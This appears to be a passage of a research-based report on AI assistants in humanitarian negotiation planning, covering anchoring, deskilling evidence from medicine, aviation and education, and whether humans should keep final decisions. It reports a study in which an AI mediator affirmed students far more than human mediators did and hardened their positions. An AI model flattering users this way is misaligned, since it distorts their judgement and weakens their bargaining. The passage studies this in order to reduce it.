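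An assistant's first draft may act as an anchor. A planner who starts from a completed Iceberg may adjust its account of the Commander only a little, even if reading the documents first would have led to a different one. The pathologists in the previous section gave an AI's estimate nearly as much influence as their own, which suggests that anchoring could also affect plans. But the experiment with the camp case did not detect it. Everyone with the completed sheet saw the same draft, so anchoring should have made their packages more alike than those of people without AI. Ma and colleagues measured how much the packages differed in meaning, with higher numbers indicating more variety. The average was 0.331 with the completed sheet and 0.340 without AI. It was lower with the chatbot (0.313) and the growing sheet (0.306), but none of the comparisons they tested showed a reliable difference.

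Planners may also overlook considerations that the tool omits. Earlier research on decision aids found that people attend to the items an aid names and miss relevant ones it leaves out. The preparation sheet explicitly included every scored topic except the risks of the package, and people with a sheet did no better on risks than people without AI. The omission may explain this result, but the chatbot group had no sheet and did not improve on risks either. There is also no sign that people with AI noticed fewer risks than they would have on their own.

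Negotiators in the co-design study also said that ChatGPT did not ask about missing information. One got it to ask questions only by breaking the task into parts and giving explicit instructions. A colleague who read the camp papers might notice that they don't say who commands the guards at night, and ask. An assistant will usually produce an analysis that looks complete but lacks that information, and the planner may never think to ask for it.

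AI tools may lead planners to prepare for a generic counterpart instead of the one they know. One negotiator who worked in Japan told the researchers that advice to seek public support might suit the United States or Europe but would fail in Japan, where people do not trust nonprofit organisations. A newcomer might not have noticed the problem. This evidence is again only suggestive, since it consists of practitioners' reports and features built into the tools.

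Trucey, for example, asks users to rate their boss's personality and then coaches them against the closest of its stored profiles. A boss who is patient with everyone except people who ask for time off would fit none of them. The interview study included a tool that maps everyone with influence over a negotiation by how much they want change and how far their influence reaches. Its instructions told the model to spread people out because a map with everyone in one quadrant would be wrong. In the camp, the Commander, the militia and the leaders of the neighbouring community might all be local figures who oppose change. An accurate map would put them close together, but the tool could present one of them as a moderate, and the planner might spend a week seeking support from someone who opposes change.

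An AI that affirms what a planner says may harden the planner's position. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI mediator that talks privately with one party before a negotiation, as human mediators do. They asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two housemates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students spoke with the AI and 18 with a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes. Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages and 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. Afterwards, the students who had talked to the AI rated the three issues as more important than before, by an average of 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important, by 0.36 points.

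Negotiators reach agreements by giving way on what matters less to them, so a planner who now thinks every one of the organisation's demands is vital has nothing to trade with the Commander. The experiment shows that the AI affirmed excessively, but it only suggests that this reduced flexibility, because the samples were small, the participants were students with an invented dispute, and the human and AI mediators differed in more than how often they affirmed.

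In the first study, a separate model screened each message before the student saw it but rejected only 2.6% of them, because a single friendly message looks harmless. In a second study with 22 students, the researchers told the mediator to affirm less and to challenge vague answers, and made the screening stricter, so that it intervened in 22.2% of messages. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, below the human level. So how agreeable an assistant is with a planner depends partly on how someone has instructed it.

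Students' trust in the mediator rose significantly in the first study but not in the second, possibly because the replies were less flattering or because the sample was small. Bergen and Kraus do not claim that the new instructions made students more flexible, and they never compared the two versions directly. There is still a good case for making an assistant less agreeable, but these students' ratings do not show that doing so produces better negotiators.

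Some of the planner's most important knowledge may never reach the assistant because it is confidential or was never written down. One negotiator in the co-design study kept security protocols and confidential documents out of ChatGPT. Another said they might note down only two points after a phone call, so there was no record to give the AI. In the camp case, a planner who withholds the encrypted note to protect the local contact who sent it will receive an Iceberg that omits it, and must then remember to correct every conclusion the note would have changed.

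Practitioners' reports indicate that they keep sensitive knowledge out of the tools. The idea that this omission distorts their judgement is a conjecture, and the experiment with 800 people can't test it because the researchers gave the assistant all fifteen documents, including the note. Negotiators also face pressure to share more. The negotiator who withheld the confidential documents became comfortable enough over time to enter transcripts of discussions. The transcripts would improve the assistant's analysis, but a leak could endanger the people in them.

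Finally, a planner may go into the meeting with a plan they cannot defend. If they copied the assistant's proposal to have independently vetted civilians do the unloading, and the Commander asks why his guards are less suitable, they may have no answer beyond the sentence the assistant wrote. One negotiator in the co-design study similarly said that a generated strategy is just a document if the person using it lacks negotiation skills.

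The lower sense of ownership in the experiment is consistent with this, but the causal link remains a conjecture. People can defend a plan that doesn't feel like theirs, as lawyers do every day, and these participants answered in writing with their notes beside them. A better test would have participants answer someone playing the Commander, without their notes.

Planners could do something similar by asking the assistant to play the Commander, but only one of the 481 people who used an assistant in the experiment did so. The assistant would also play him according to its own account of him. If he is really afraid of his guards and the assistant plays him as someone who wants recognition, the planner will have prepared for the wrong motive.

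## Deskilling: whether professionals lose abilities they stop using

Deskilling is a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with an aid. A planner who has prepared every negotiation with an assistant for two years may have to work without it because the camp has no connection or the documents are too sensitive to share. They also work without it whenever they meet the Commander. The experiments on negotiation each lasted a single session, which is too short to measure deskilling, so the evidence comes from doctors, pilots, pupils and programmers.

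### Losing a skill, never learning it, and leaving it unused

People use "deskilling" for three problems that need different remedies. An experienced planner may lose an ability they once had, such as noticing that a report is second-hand. A recruit who has always had an assistant may never acquire that ability. A planner may keep the ability but stop using it while the assistant is part of the job, even on days when they work alone. Once the assistant is gone, that planner reads as closely as ever. Practice should help the planner who has lost the ability, and the recruit needs teaching, but the planner who has only stopped using it has nothing to relearn.

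Berzin and Topol use "deskilling" for losing a skill, "never-skilling" for failing to learn it, and "mis-skilling" for learning an aid's mistakes, as Vicente and Matute's volunteers did with mock tissue samples. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) adopts Berzin and Topol's terms.

Each problem needs its own kind of study.

| Problem | Whom to test | What to compare | Result that would show it |
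|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | People who could do the work before | Their unaided work before they had the aid and well after they gave it up, beside similar people who never had it | Users fall further than non-users and stay down |
| Skill never learned | Beginners | Unaided tests of people assigned at random to learn with or without the aid | Those who learned with the aid do worse, including on a later test |
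| Skill left unused | Experienced users | Their unaided work while the aid is part of the job, and again once it has gone | Performance falls, then recovers |

A plain before-and-after comparison can mislead, because the cases and the working conditions change too. Following similar people without the aid over the same period allows researchers to subtract that change:

effect of the aid = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

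None of the studies below of people who already had the skill includes a comparison group working without the tool, so in each of them something else could have caused a decline or hidden one. For example, if planners with an assistant fell from 70 to 62 on an unaided test over a year, while planners without one fell from 70 to 66 because the second test was harder, the assistant would account for four of the eight points lost.

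### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. Some of the growths doctors find, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. It switched on for some dates and off for others, so doctors still worked unaided in about half of their examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system's introduction with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the system. The 19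 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The detection rate of the seven inexperienced endoscopists, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, rose from 31.9% without AI to 39.5% with it. The rate of the six experienced endoscopists did not rise (28.3% without AI and 26.7% with it). After the AI was withdrawn, neither group's rate differed reliably from its starting rate.

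Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not one between rival camps.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| When the later ones took place | While the doctors used AI on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with the size judged by eye |
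| Detection without AI | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |
| Odds of detection, after against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

### Other explanations for the Polish fall

On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the Polish study, the country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), considered the heavier workload a plausible alternative explanation for the fall in adenoma detection. Doctors with more patients may hurry and find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Knowing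 how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to settle the question, but Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) points out that the study has no record of it.

The patients changed as well. More of the later ones were men, which should have raised detection, and their median age was 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Detection still fell after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was over 60. Age alone probably explains little. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so even a six-point drop in the older group's share would have lowered the overall rate by only a little over one point.

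Chance is a more serious alternative explanation for the fall. The centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest, one of them by 12.1 points from 39.7%, and unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing else changes. Roughly two thirds of the fall came from the five female endoscopists, who started far above the fourteen men. The women's rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be noise. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed about the same (0.062 and 0.063), although these are too rare for the study to rule out a difference.

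Even if the fall is real, it could reflect a shift in effort rather than a loss of skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps concentrate on other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to maintain the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the doctors found fewer adenomas with the AI on (25.3%) than before it was introduced. Replying to the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

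The 25.3% rate for aided examinations was 2.9 points higher than the unaided rate in the same months, so comparing only those months would suggest that the AI helped. But it was 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate in the earlier months, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials make these systems look better than they are, because the doctors in the unaided arm have got used to help. Zhou replied that nobody can tell without checking who did the unaided examinations in each trial. An organisation that tested an assistant by having the same planners use it on alternate cases would face the same uncertainty.

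### How much the Norwegian result rules out

The Norwegian study's finding of no difference is fairly good evidence against a lasting six-point fall among experienced endoscopists. Treating every examination as independent, the standard formula gives the study about a 90% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one in that group, and about a 60% chance among inexperienced endoscopists. The evidence is weaker for the inexperienced group, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

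Beginners improve with practice, so learning during the roughly 17 months between the inexperienced group's first and last phases could have hidden a loss of skill. Their patients also changed, with more symptomatic cases and less inflammatory bowel disease. Adjusting for such differences almost eliminated the apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3%.

The evidence from the experienced group has a different weakness. The AI didn't improve their detection while they had it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. If they mostly ignored it, they kept practising the skill and wouldn't be expected to lose it. In that case, the study shows what happens to experts who have an aid available, but not to experts who depend on one.

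Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be correct. In Poland, researchers measured unaided work while the doctors were still using the AI for part of the week. In Norway, they measured it after the AI had been withdrawn, so the effect may pass once the aid is gone. The Polish doctors still worked unaided about half the time, yet their detection rate fell within months, while the Norwegian doctors did a whole phase of examinations with the AI and kept their rate. If lack of practice were the cause, the results should have been reversed. A change in attention or a busier clinic fits the Polish data better than a decline in ability does.

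To confirm this, someone would have to measure the same doctors while they were using the AI and again after its removal, and neither team did both. The two studies are also consistent with a small lasting loss. The Polish interval and the one for experienced Norwegians both include odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.89, which would mean a fall of roughly two to five percentage points from a starting rate of 28%. (This treats the two measures of detection as equivalent, though they differ slightly.) Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection held up after AI was introduced, but those doctors also had years to improve for other reasons.

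*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinicians and AI up to August 2026, classed the Polish result as a signal, meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to confounding. The Polish study was the only one on skill retention among the nine that the review appraised in detail.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists, and the autopilot does most of the flying they would otherwise do by hand. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The automation flew in some situations, the pilots steered by hand in others, and in the hardest they steered by hand using only the basic instruments. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers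 measured the share of tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the required speed, altitude or course. They also asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew.

In a study of 16 pilots, even those who said they seldom practised could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who reported more unrelated thoughts while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks, so it may matter whether pilots follow the flight mentally. But this is a correlation in a small sample, and pilots whose minds wander may differ in other ways.

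Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reported the study as showing that heavy use of automation causes pilots to lose these cognitive skills. The study can't establish this, because nobody had tested the same pilots before their years with automation, and some may never have been very good at tracking position without a map. If automation did erode one set of abilities and spare the other, the spared abilities probably last longer or still get more practice. Pilots who supervise an autopilot still scan the instruments, but the map display has made it unnecessary for them to work out where they are.

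### Learning with an assistant

The evidence that people fail to learn a skill when they rely on automated tools is better than the evidence that they lose a skill they already have, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to train with or without the tools.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, then the pupils did practice problems and sat an exam without books or computers. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third set of classes had a tutor built on the same model. The researchers had given this tutor the correct solutions and pupils' common mistakes, and told it to give hints but not the answer.

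| | Practice marks, compared with books only | Exam marks, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No reliable difference |

Pupils with the ordinary version tended to ask it for the answer. They did better in practice and worse in the exam, and did not realise that they had learned less. The tutor version avoided this harm, which is good evidence that an assistant's behaviour matters. But the tutor version both withheld answers and had the correct ones to begin with, so the experiment can't show which change helped. It also more than doubled practice marks without any detectable gain in the exam. A planning manager who judged recruits by the briefs they produced with an assistant would likewise not see how well they could work without it.

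In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library for handling several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution if asked. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. In a quiz immediately afterwards, they scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, probably because the programmers who worked alone had run into more errors and had to fix them.

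Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Programmers who had it write the code, or who kept pasting in errors for it to fix, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it generate code and then questioned it until they understood the result, scored 65% or more. The groups were small, with two to seven members each. People also chose their own way of working, so more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more.

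*Borrowed or kept?* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned participants to write with AI after committing to a position of their own, to write by adopting the AI's output, or to work without AI. Twenty minutes later, all of them reasoned without help. Those who had adopted the AI's output did worse than those who had never used it, but those who had committed to a position first did not. Twenty minutes is too short to show that anyone failed to acquire a lasting skill, because someone who has just spent a session copying may reason less well for a few hours and recover by the next day.

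Trainee endoscopists provide a contrast. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees and less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It identifies their later unaided performance as the priority question for future research. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, retrospectively compared six endoscopists who had trained either with AI or conventionally, and reported that those trained with AI later did independent work of better quality. Six people are too few to settle much, but the Norwegian beginners also showed no visible harm.

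The difference probably lies in what the aid leaves for the learner to do. A box around a polyp immediately shows a trainee what they should have seen, but they still have to steer the camera, examine the spot and judge it themselves. A chat assistant that writes the code or solves the equation leaves the learner with no attempt of their own to compare with the finished product. An assistant that fills in the Commander's Iceberg does the same to the planner, unless the planner has made one first.

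### Which skills fade first

Psychologists were studying how skills fade without practice long before AI. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments and found that the loss grew with time, reaching about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. At that point, the typical person performed worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that required accuracy than on those that required speed.

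The usual explanation for why motor skills outlast cognitive ones is that continuous movement supplies its own prompts. A pilot who drifts off course sees the error on the instruments and corrects it, and each correction leads to the next. Someone carrying out a procedure from memory has to recall each step without a reminder, and a skipped step may not show. Research in the 1970s found the same pattern in pilots after breaks from flying. Those who had learned instrument flying well kept their motor skills, but within months they became worse at carrying out procedures from memory and keeping track of their position.

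People lose a skill more slowly if they have practised it well past the point of first getting it right. Many people in the experiments had only recently learned the task, so the average loss is not a reliable forecast for a negotiator with twenty years' experience. People also relearn a faded skill faster than they learned it the first time. An experienced planner who finds the analysis hard after two years of using an automated assistant may need only a few cases to get the skill back, provided they notice the loss before they need it.

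### From the clinic and the cockpit to the camp

If the pilots are a guide, planners will probably keep the skills they use face to face. Negotiators use these skills in every meeting, such as staying calm when the Commander raises his voice, judging when to let a silence run and refusing politely, and no assistant does these things for them. The abilities at risk are the ones that correspond to a pilot's ability to track a position without a map. A planner needs to remember, with no document open, which source reported that guards were selling food, and to notice that none of the papers mentions who commands the guards at night. They also need to work out how a new demand affects the rest of the package while the Commander is still talking. These cognitive skills depend on recall and develop during the hours of preparation that an assistant shortens.

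A planner who had lost these abilities might not look any less competent. They would speak as fluently as before and have a better-looking brief, and the weakness would show only when the conversation turned to something the brief didn't cover.

Deskilling is hard to detect in professionals who handle few cases. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 examinations before and 820 after, which a group of endoscopists can do in a few months. A planner who prepared ten negotiations a year would need 82 years to reach the first 820. Scoring performance on a finer scale than success or failure would reduce the number needed, but negotiations also vary far more than colonoscopies, which increases it. Few organisations will therefore ever have figures showing whether their negotiators are getting worse.

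Slow feedback makes it hard for planners to notice that they are losing skill. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only where the environment is regular enough to learn and they get practice with prompt feedback. A programmer finds out within seconds that the code doesn't run, but a planner whose offer fails can blame the militia, the timing or the interpreter, and may be right. Even the pupils in the mathematics experiment, who were about to sit an exam, could not tell that they had learned less.

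However, if negotiators get little usable feedback, some of what experienced ones believe about militia commanders may never have been true, and losing those beliefs would do no harm. Negotiators might even learn things from an assistant's account of how similar disputes ended that they could not learn from their own few cases. This argument has some force for general beliefs about how commanders behave, but much less for the skill of reading fifteen documents closely and noticing where they conflict, because a planner can check that work against the documents the same evening.

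The concern is greater for recruits than for veterans. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill among experienced professionals is weak, and they would probably relearn quickly. But two randomised experiments found that people learned less when an assistant could do the task for them. The camp experiment cannot show whether the novices who caught up with AI's help learned anything they could use on the next case, because they had its output in front of them when they answered. Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Similarly, the negotiators who now catch an assistant's misreading of a commander learned to read commanders without an assistant.

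## Whether the human should keep the final decision

If future planners may be worse at catching an assistant's misreadings, an organisation has to ask why they should have the last word at all. The case for giving it to them has four premises:

- People catch errors that the aid makes.
- People know things that the aid does not.
- Someone must be answerable to those whom the decision affects.
- People need unaided skill for the times when the aid fails.

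A human who makes the final decision can catch the aid's errors and use information it lacks. Both matter because they lead to better decisions, so a good enough aid could make them unnecessary. Even if the aid were perfect, someone might still need to be answerable for the decision.

### Catching the aid's errors

Experiments on complacency and automation bias found that people who check an automated aid miss many of its errors. That alone is a weak reason to take the final decision away from them, because catching three errors in ten is still better than catching none. A stronger reason is that people also overrule the aid when it is right, and may add more errors than they remove.

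*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

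One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people with the final say got four fewer answers right in every hundred than the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, which would explain both rows of the table.

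The comparison is a little unfair to people working with AI, because the higher score in an experiment can partly reflect luck, and an organisation has to choose between its planners and its aid before it knows the scores. But the pattern has persisted with newer tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Almost none of the 420 papers were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35, or 0.20 without outlying experiments). The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, the results varied widely, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

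An average score counts every error equally, so it can understate the value of giving a person the final say. A planner who overrules an assistant's correct meeting dates but also stops it from breaching a red line may lower the score and still be worth having. To defend the final say on these grounds, though, someone would have to show that people are better at catching grave errors than minor ones, and the automation-bias experiments give little reason to assume they are.

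A better approach is to give people the final decision only on the parts of a job they do better than the AI. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different subtasks, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test. In the camp, the aid could find every passage about the guards while the planner judged whether to believe the local contact.

### A bargaining game with known payoffs

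In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested who should make the final decision in a negotiation. Their 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had a private, randomly assigned value for each colour. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them to make the trade. After nine turns, the researchers paid players a bonus based on the value they had gained.

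Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. The same model powered all three, and players chose each turn whether to use it.

When players were asked which AI they would choose for another game, 44% picked the advisor and 19% the delegate. Yet only the delegate appreciably increased groups' gains. Groups without AI, in an earlier study, had reached 53.7% of the largest total gain available, which the researchers could calculate because they had set every chip's value. The delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the coach 2.6 and the advisor 0.6.

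Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the advisor, making the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30.5% of players with the coach changed their offer after its comments. In advisor games, accepted trades that the AI helped propose produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for those that players proposed by hand.

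Dilution can't be the whole explanation. Players used the advisor for 55% of their offers and the delegate for 49%, and the accepted AI-assisted trades were worth nearly the same in both games (3.20 and 3.29). The larger difference was in the trades players proposed by hand, which were worth 3.11 in delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate's good offers improved the other trades, but acknowledge that stronger players may have chosen to play by hand. The advisor also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving players less time to consider its suggestion.

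The gain is uncertain. It is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033) but not after correction for the three comparisons (*p* = 0.10), and the players without AI came from a different study. AI agents playing only against one another reached 59.5% of the maximum, while groups with a delegate, in which people still made half the offers, reached about 62%. The experiment is therefore some evidence that people can waste good advice, but weak evidence that removing them from the decision helps.

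The game's results can be measured because its payoffs are known, but this also limits its relevance to the camp. In the game, anyone can calculate that rejecting a good trade is a mistake. Food Without Borders would have to decide how many meals a loss of neutrality is worth before a decision aid could maximise its gain, and that judgement is a large part of the decision. A cautious offer that counts as a loss in the game might be wise in the camp if it lets the planner find out whether the Commander keeps his word.

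Everyone who could lose from a trade in the game was a player and could at least decline offers, whereas the refugees take no part in the meeting between the planner and the Commander. The players also did not have to deal with one another again. Zhu and colleagues note that the small, even swaps people prefer may build trust over a longer relationship, and that professionals who keep control of important decisions may be acting sensibly, since they will have to account for mistakes.

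### Knowing what the aid does not

In *Re-Programming Peace*, a student-led paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Mathen and Sharma (2025) argue that AI can detect statistical patterns but cannot grasp the experience of historical trauma or what a culture will not accept. Data from conflict zones is also often incomplete or disputed. They cite the United Nations' use of AI to analyse the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, where the tool explored options and was not expected to give definitive answers.

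One objection is that a planner can tell the aid what it lacks. The negotiator's warning that seeking public support would fail in Japan fits in one sentence, which anyone could type into an assistant. Experienced people can also be wrong about a culture. And whether the assistant "grasps" trauma may matter less than whether it predicts how people will react, which Mathen and Sharma argue about but do not test.

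Some knowledge is harder to pass on, though. The planner may have to withhold the local contact's note, and may not realise a detail matters until the Commander says something that makes it relevant. In these cases the planner knows more than the aid, but that doesn't mean they should overrule it.

Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases like this one, so the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour. The planner then learns something the aid did not use. If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice would be equally bad, the planner should overrule the aid only if that information is more than nine times as likely to appear when the aid is wrong as when it is right.

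| What the planner learns | Chance of learning it if the aid is wrong | Chance if the aid is right | Chance that the aid is right after all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague rumour that guards sell food | 30% | 15% | 82% |
| A detailed note from a reliable contact | 60% | 5% | 43% |

The rumour should make the planner less confident without changing the decision, but the note should change it. If the aid were right 98% of the time, it would still have an 80% chance of being right even given the note. Local knowledge therefore justifies overruling a better aid less often, and a planner who overrules it on every hunch will do worse than one who never does. The planner still needs the power to overrule the aid, because otherwise the note could not change the decision.

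### Answering to the people affected

Suppose the refugees' committee asks why guards are now carrying away some of the food. If the planner answers that the assistant is usually right, they give a reason to trust the assistant but say nothing about the camp. Jovchevski and colleagues call this a second-order reason. First-order reasons bear directly on whether the decision is permissible. Examples are how hungry the guards' families are and how many more people would eat if the trucks arrived a week sooner.

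Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whoever makes a grave decision owes the people affected first-order reasons, because giving those reasons expresses concern for them. The argument draws on the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics object that a machine cannot appreciate the value of the life it ends. Keeping a person in the process for this reason achieves nothing if that person merely approves what the machine recommends.

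Their cases involve people who follow an aid despite evidence against it. But the objection is about the planner's reasons, so it can apply even when the advice is good. The planner might believe a concession is wrong, make it because the assistant recommended it, and then see it succeed. The refugees would be better off, but the planner still couldn't tell them why it was right to risk their food.

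The refugees might reasonably prefer getting food to getting an explanation. If a better tool gets food to more people, insisting that a planner understand each decision could lead to deaths. We also often accept second-order reasons from other people. A doctor can prescribe a drug because trials show that it works, without knowing how. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably does much better than people and they cannot check it, or would take unreasonably long to do so.

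A good record is a reason to follow the aid only in cases like those in the record. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but still accepts its high-risk label for an applicant with an irregular income. The officer's experience with the system has generally been good, but that gives little support for this decision. Similarly, a planner who cites an aid's record must be able to explain why this camp resembles the earlier ones, which requires some knowledge of the camp.

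This reply doesn't show that a planner must make every decision personally. An organisation could openly adopt a policy of following the aid on certain questions, and its directors could answer for it. That would be more honest than having a planner sign decisions they had not really made. But Mathen and Sharma argue that deliberation between people is part of what makes a peace agreement legitimate, and a policy made at headquarters can't provide that deliberation in the camp.

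### Blame without control

Keeping a person in charge on paper can also do harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and described how responsibility can fall on someone who had little control over what happened. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

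*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI. If a medical chatbot recommends drugs that should not be combined, people may blame the nurse whose job was to catch the error. The paper also cites Air France flight 447, where the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so only the pilots could be blamed.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that, after a morally bad outcome, participants held a person more responsible if their teammate was an AI than if it was another person. But people do not always blame the human more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

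In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied people overseeing an AI system that narrowed their choices to six, four, two or one. The number of options did not affect how responsible participants considered the AI or its developer. If this holds outside the experiment, a planner whose only real option is to approve can't expect others to accept a larger share of the responsibility.

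An organisation can take away a planner's control without changing the software. Jovchevski and colleagues cite American doctors who risk being flagged as overprescribers, or even losing their licence, if they prescribe outside the recommendations of a system called NarxCare. If headquarters asks planners for a written justification only when they reject the assistant's advice, they will learn to accept it. Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", in which the AI's proposal goes ahead unless the user stops it in time. This might save effort on small decisions, but a planner who was busy with the trucks when the window closed would be responsible for an offer they had never considered.

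The need for someone to answer for a decision is a reason to give the planner the final say only if the planner has the time, information and authority to reject the tool's recommendation. Otherwise, the refugees can blame the planner, but nobody can explain the decision to them or change it.

### Keeping the skill to decide alone

Aids fail, and the planner always meets the Commander without one, so the organisation needs people who can judge a concession themselves. The strongest objection to giving planners the final say for this reason is that approving recommendations does little to preserve the ability to work them out, as Bainbridge's control-room operators found. Planners could instead rehearse old cases, as pilots practise emergencies in a simulator with no passengers at risk. Letting a planner overrule a better aid in a real negotiation just for practice would put the refugees at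 risk.

This objection shows that preserving skill is not a reason for humans to keep the final decision in every case, but it does not show that handing over decisions does no harm. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, so an aid that does better in those comparisons may still leave its users less able to work without it. Beginners are probably most at risk, and may need to make real decisions themselves where an error would do little harm.

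### Conceding part of a red line

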